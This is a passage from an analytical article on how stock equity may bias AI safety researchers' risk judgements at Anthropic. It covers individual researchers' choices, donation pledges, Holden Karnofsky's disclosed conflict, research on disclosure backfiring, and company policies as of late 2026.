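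Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity, given that his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real. Equity might bias his assessment of the risks, or he might see the risks clearly and still prefer what was good for shareholders to what was good for the world. He thought refusing equity would go a long way towards solving both problems, although a salary can also make people reluctant to annoy their employer.

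He planned to accept the equity anyway, at least for now. He could donate some of the money, and he valued the security, the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family or raise children. He intended to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose value. If his role or the wider situation changed, he might sell the stock or give it up.

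Postponing the decision to give up equity could make it harder. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion early in 2026 to more than $1.1 trillion at its listing, so anyone who found a grant hard to refuse in 2025 would lose much more by giving it up now. They would also have spent a year with colleagues who kept their grants.

Carlsmith was also unsure what the general rule should be. If a company pays its safety staff the same total in cash, they give up only the chance of future gains. If it doesn't, and people still expect them to refuse equity, they take a very large pay cut that their colleagues don't. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then work on making models more powerful instead. Scholl's proposal avoids this problem, but only if the company agrees to it.

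### "A tiny tiny fraction"

Drake Thomas, who worked on training Anthropic's models and owned equity in the company, said in the discussion that the stock hardly affected his decisions. He admitted to many other biases, which came from the people around him, his stable, high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting someone's feelings, and the appeal of being an insider. He thought the prospect of losing money on the stock contributed "a tiny tiny fraction" of the total, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had at least ten times as much influence on how a person thinks about AI.

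As evidence, Thomas said that he had argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember ever thinking about his equity while doing so. He also thought that someone whose decisions depended on the value of their stock would try much harder to reduce their taxes than he did.

Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders were entitled to doubt him. The mock lawsuit experiments support the commenter's point, since the negotiators seemed unaware of their own bias.

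The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what Thomas did rather than what he noticed himself thinking. But it mainly shows that he wasn't deliberately pursuing money. Someone who neglects their tax return can still read a paper about slowing AI progress more critically than they otherwise would.

Thomas may well be right that social surroundings matter more than equity, but as someone else in the discussion pointed out, that doesn't mean a company should ignore equity. That commenter thought people should refuse the stock and also make an explicit plan to resist their friends' influence. A company can change how it pays its evaluators much more easily than it can change whom they socialize with.

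Another participant thought it mattered more for Carlsmith to refuse equity than for Thomas to, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where the public needed to trust him. Thomas agreed that Carlsmith had a stronger reason to reassure outsiders, but doubted that refusing the stock would improve Carlsmith's judgement much.

Readers can't easily settle such questions from a person's reasoning. In a reply to Carlsmith's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn wrote that Carlsmith seemed to be "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Richard Chappell thought Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger. The post fits both descriptions, because a careful argument for a profitable conclusion may or may not be motivated reasoning.

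### Selling shares and setting rules in advance

Researchers who already own equity can remove their stake by selling it once the company allows them to. Anthropic's lock-up makes this slow. Public companies also usually forbid staff to offset their stake by betting against the company's stock.

Selling shares is also harder for evaluators because they learn important things before investors do. An evaluator who discovers that a new model has failed a safety test and sells before the public finds out could break insider trading law. American rules let employees avoid this by scheduling sales in advance, while they have no such information. A schedule also stops colleagues from treating each sale as a sign that the evaluator has lost confidence in the company.

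Researchers who sell their shares usually have to pay tax on the gains. When American federal officials have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, they can postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but AI researchers don't have this option. Even a diversified fund would leave them partly exposed to AI, because the largest technology companies make up so much of the stock market. Scholl thought that people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell their other AI stocks too, though he admitted this would be hard. He considered their stake in their own employer a much more serious problem, because they have more influence over its value.

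Divestment should have the same effect on timelines as cash pay, though perhaps more slowly. A researcher who has held a large stake for four years may have formed beliefs, and made public forecasts, that they continue to hold after selling it.

Another Anthropic employee tried to limit the influence of money without giving it up by writing down conditions for quitting, some before joining and others when a topic such as the company's Responsible Scaling Policy came up later. One condition was a severe or wilful violation of that policy. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Such a list could protect what a person says and does from the influence of money, since conditions are harder to change once they are set. But the employee still has to judge whether the company has met them. After Anthropic issued a third version of the policy,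 a critic asked why the changes didn't count as a violation and what would. A condition such as "if Anthropic trains a model that fails this test" would leave less room for motivated reasoning than one that depends on the word "severe".

### Donation pledges

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Some employees have also made pledges, which the company offered to match. According to Thomas, relatively early staff could pledge up to half of their equity to charity, and Anthropic would donate three times that amount. Later staff could pledge up to a quarter, which the company would match one for one. *akrolsmir's shortform* quotes a careers page that confirms the terms for later staff.

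Suppose an early employee has $100 in shares, pledges $50 and receives the 3:1 match. If Anthropic also pays the match in shares, the employee keeps shares worth $50 and the charities get shares worth $200. A 10% fall in the share price then costs the employee $5 and the charities $20. The table shows the same calculation for the other arrangements, treating the founders' pledge as unmatched.

| For every $100 in shares | Holder keeps | Charities get | Holder's loss if shares fall 10% | Charities' loss |
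|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $100 | $0 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Later staff: pledge of 25%, matched 1:1 | $75 | $50 | $7.50 | $5 |
| Early staff: pledge of 50%, matched 3:1 | $50 | $200 | $5.00 | $20 |
| Founders: pledge of 80%, no match | $20 | $80 | $2.00 | $8 |

The early employee's personal stake has halved, but the total amount that depends on Anthropic's share price has gone from $100 to $250. Let w be how much the employee values a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of their own. A 10% fall used to feel like a loss of $10, and it now feels like

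$5 + $20 × w

This is more than $10 whenever w is above 0.25, so an employee who values a charity's dollar even a third as much as their own has a larger stake in the share price after the pledge than before. If Anthropic instead matched with a fixed sum in cash, the charities would lose only $5, and the pledge would reduce the stake of anyone who valued their own dollar more than a charity's.

A pledge therefore weakens the selfish motive for believing in a short timeline, but it may strengthen the altruistic one. Someone who sincerely wants to pay for malaria nets or AI safety research could be just as eager to conclude that the shares will be worth a lot as someone who wants the money for themselves, and might be less suspicious of their own motives.

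Thomas had made a legally binding pledge of half his equity. He accepted that the pledged money was a source of bias, but argued that his own shares added little to it. Other employees planned to give far larger sums to similar causes, so even without any stock he would have had about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If he is right, cash pay can't remove this motive either, because an evaluator with no stock would still want the shares to rise if their favourite charities expected donations from Anthropic employees.

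Planning to donate can also make people slower to sell. Thomas believed that many staff who could sell shares at earlier company-arranged sales had used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, because the tax rules made this a powerful way to increase their later donations. This made sense if they expected the shares to rise, but it also meant that some of the most generous employees increased their exposure when they could have reduced it.

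Pledges don't always lead to donations. According to Fortune (2026), critics complained that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth, had yet to follow through. By one count, only 36% of the original signers who have died had fulfilled the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to one of the founders, said that their 80% pledge did not legally bind his wife. By his account, then, the founders' promise is less reliable than a binding pledge like the one Thomas made.

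A founder who keeps the promise and retains a fifth of a $20 billion holding will still have $4 billion in shares. A 10% fall in the share price would cost that founder $400 million, 200 times the entire $2 million holding in the earlier example. The pledge therefore doesn't make a founder a disinterested judge of when AGI will arrive, though it may reassure people who dislike the idea of AI billionaires.

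### Holden Karnofsky's conflict of interest

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a former OpenAI employee. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy to analyse AI risks at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, but remained on Open Philanthropy's board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that he no longer took much part in making grants and wanted to end any confusion about this, especially given his marriage.

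This was a partial recusal, in which he stepped back from decisions where he had a private interest. Recusal works for grants because somebody else can approve them. It works less well at AI companies, where a safety researcher who stepped back from a decision to release a model would probably hand it to a colleague with the same kind of stock. Researchers also can't recuse themselves from forming a view on when AGI will arrive.

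One reader thought the move had made the problem worse, since Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether the couple might convert equity into cash. Karnofsky replied that this was his wife's decision, that her shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, with or without equity. He said he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and that people would have to judge his arguments on their merits.

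He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the equity if it worked. This is some evidence that the equity did not bias his policy recommendations, though someone who favours a pause can still be biased about how soon it is needed. He joined Anthropic himself in early 2025.

The argument about voting rights may be weaker now. Since the listing, Anthropic's founders have held their joint majority of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, so selling ordinary stock might barely reduce their control. His marriage remains the stronger argument, because selling the stock would remove a financial stake but leave the much closer tie between the couple and the company.

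Karnofsky relied mostly on disclosure. In comments collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if the other person might not know about it. But he declined to say how much equity his wife owned, because he thought readers had enough context without the figure. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that tens of billions of dollars would bring far more power than one billion, even to someone who planned to give it away. Anthropic's listing has since put each founder's stake at nearly $20 billion, which gives a rough figure for hers.

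Karnofsky also warned readers against inferring too much from the conflict. He said some people had wrongly assumed, more than once, that his marriage meant he agreed with Anthropic on a particular issue. He didn't deny that the marriage might affect his views.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely sent the participants suggestions.

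Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Among those paid more when the guess was high, advisers whose conflict stayed hidden suggested about $20, and those who knew it had been disclosed to the guesser suggested about $24. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Guessers who were told of the conflict earned less than those who weren't, while their advisers earned more.

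The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once listeners have been warned. In later experiments, the researchers found that people considered biased advice more acceptable after a disclosure.

The same thing could happen when a safety researcher discloses equity. Suppose a researcher privately expects AGI in 2032 but would normally tell a journalist 2031. After mentioning their Anthropic stock, they might feel entitled to say 2029. If the journalist adds only one year to allow for the stock, the published date will be 2030, a year further from the researcher's belief than it would have been without the disclosure.

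The coin experiment probably overstates the danger for well-known experts. Its advisers were anonymous, advised strangers and had no reputation to protect. A researcher who publishes forecasts under their own name will have to defend them to colleagues for years, although they may have sold their shares long before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right. But the listener's task is harder than in the experiment. The guessers knew that their advisers wanted a high number, whereas someone who hears that AGI is close and dangerous may not know whether to adjust the date, or in which direction.

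Disclosure could affect the timelines researchers hold, but only indirectly, by making people embarrassed to have a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, more of them refused it if they had to disclose it. Publishing evaluators' holdings might therefore work best at a company that also let them take cash instead of equity.

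### What companies had adopted by December 2026

No frontier AI company had announced a cash-only pay scale for risk evaluators by early December 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had advertised for a head of preparedness, the kind of job Scholl had in mind, and offered equity on top of the salary. None of the companies had announced windfall equity or a requirement that safety staff sell their shares, either.

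Anthropic had gone furthest with donations, but it had reduced its match for new recruits from 3:1 to 1:1. akrolsmir noticed the change and asked for the reason. A smaller match leaves more of the recruits' wealth in their own hands, but it also reduces the sum that their charities stand to lose, so it isn't clear whether the change makes the conflict of interest better or worse.

Because Anthropic now trades publicly, American securities law requires its directors and top executives to report their holdings and trades in company stock. Ordinary safety researchers don't have to, so a journalist who interviews one still has to ask about theirs.

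Anthropic's rules have also included a narrow form of recusal. Thomas obtained and published the company's certificate of incorporation as of March 2025. It gave a chief executive who sat on the board an extra vote to break ties, except on matters where that person had a conflict of interest. Under Delaware law, owning stock that rises and falls with other shareholders' stock doesn't ordinarily count as a conflict, so the exception would not have stopped a chief executive with a $20 billion stake from breaking a tie about whether to release a model.

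The members of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board must be financially disinterested, but they are not on the staff and rely on others for much of what they know. One commenter suggested that the trust employ a member of the alignment team to report to it regularly. Anthropic could not fire this person, who would see the same unreleased models as their colleagues but own no equity. That would make them the closest real equivalent of the cash-paid twin. Anthropic had not announced such a post by December 2026.
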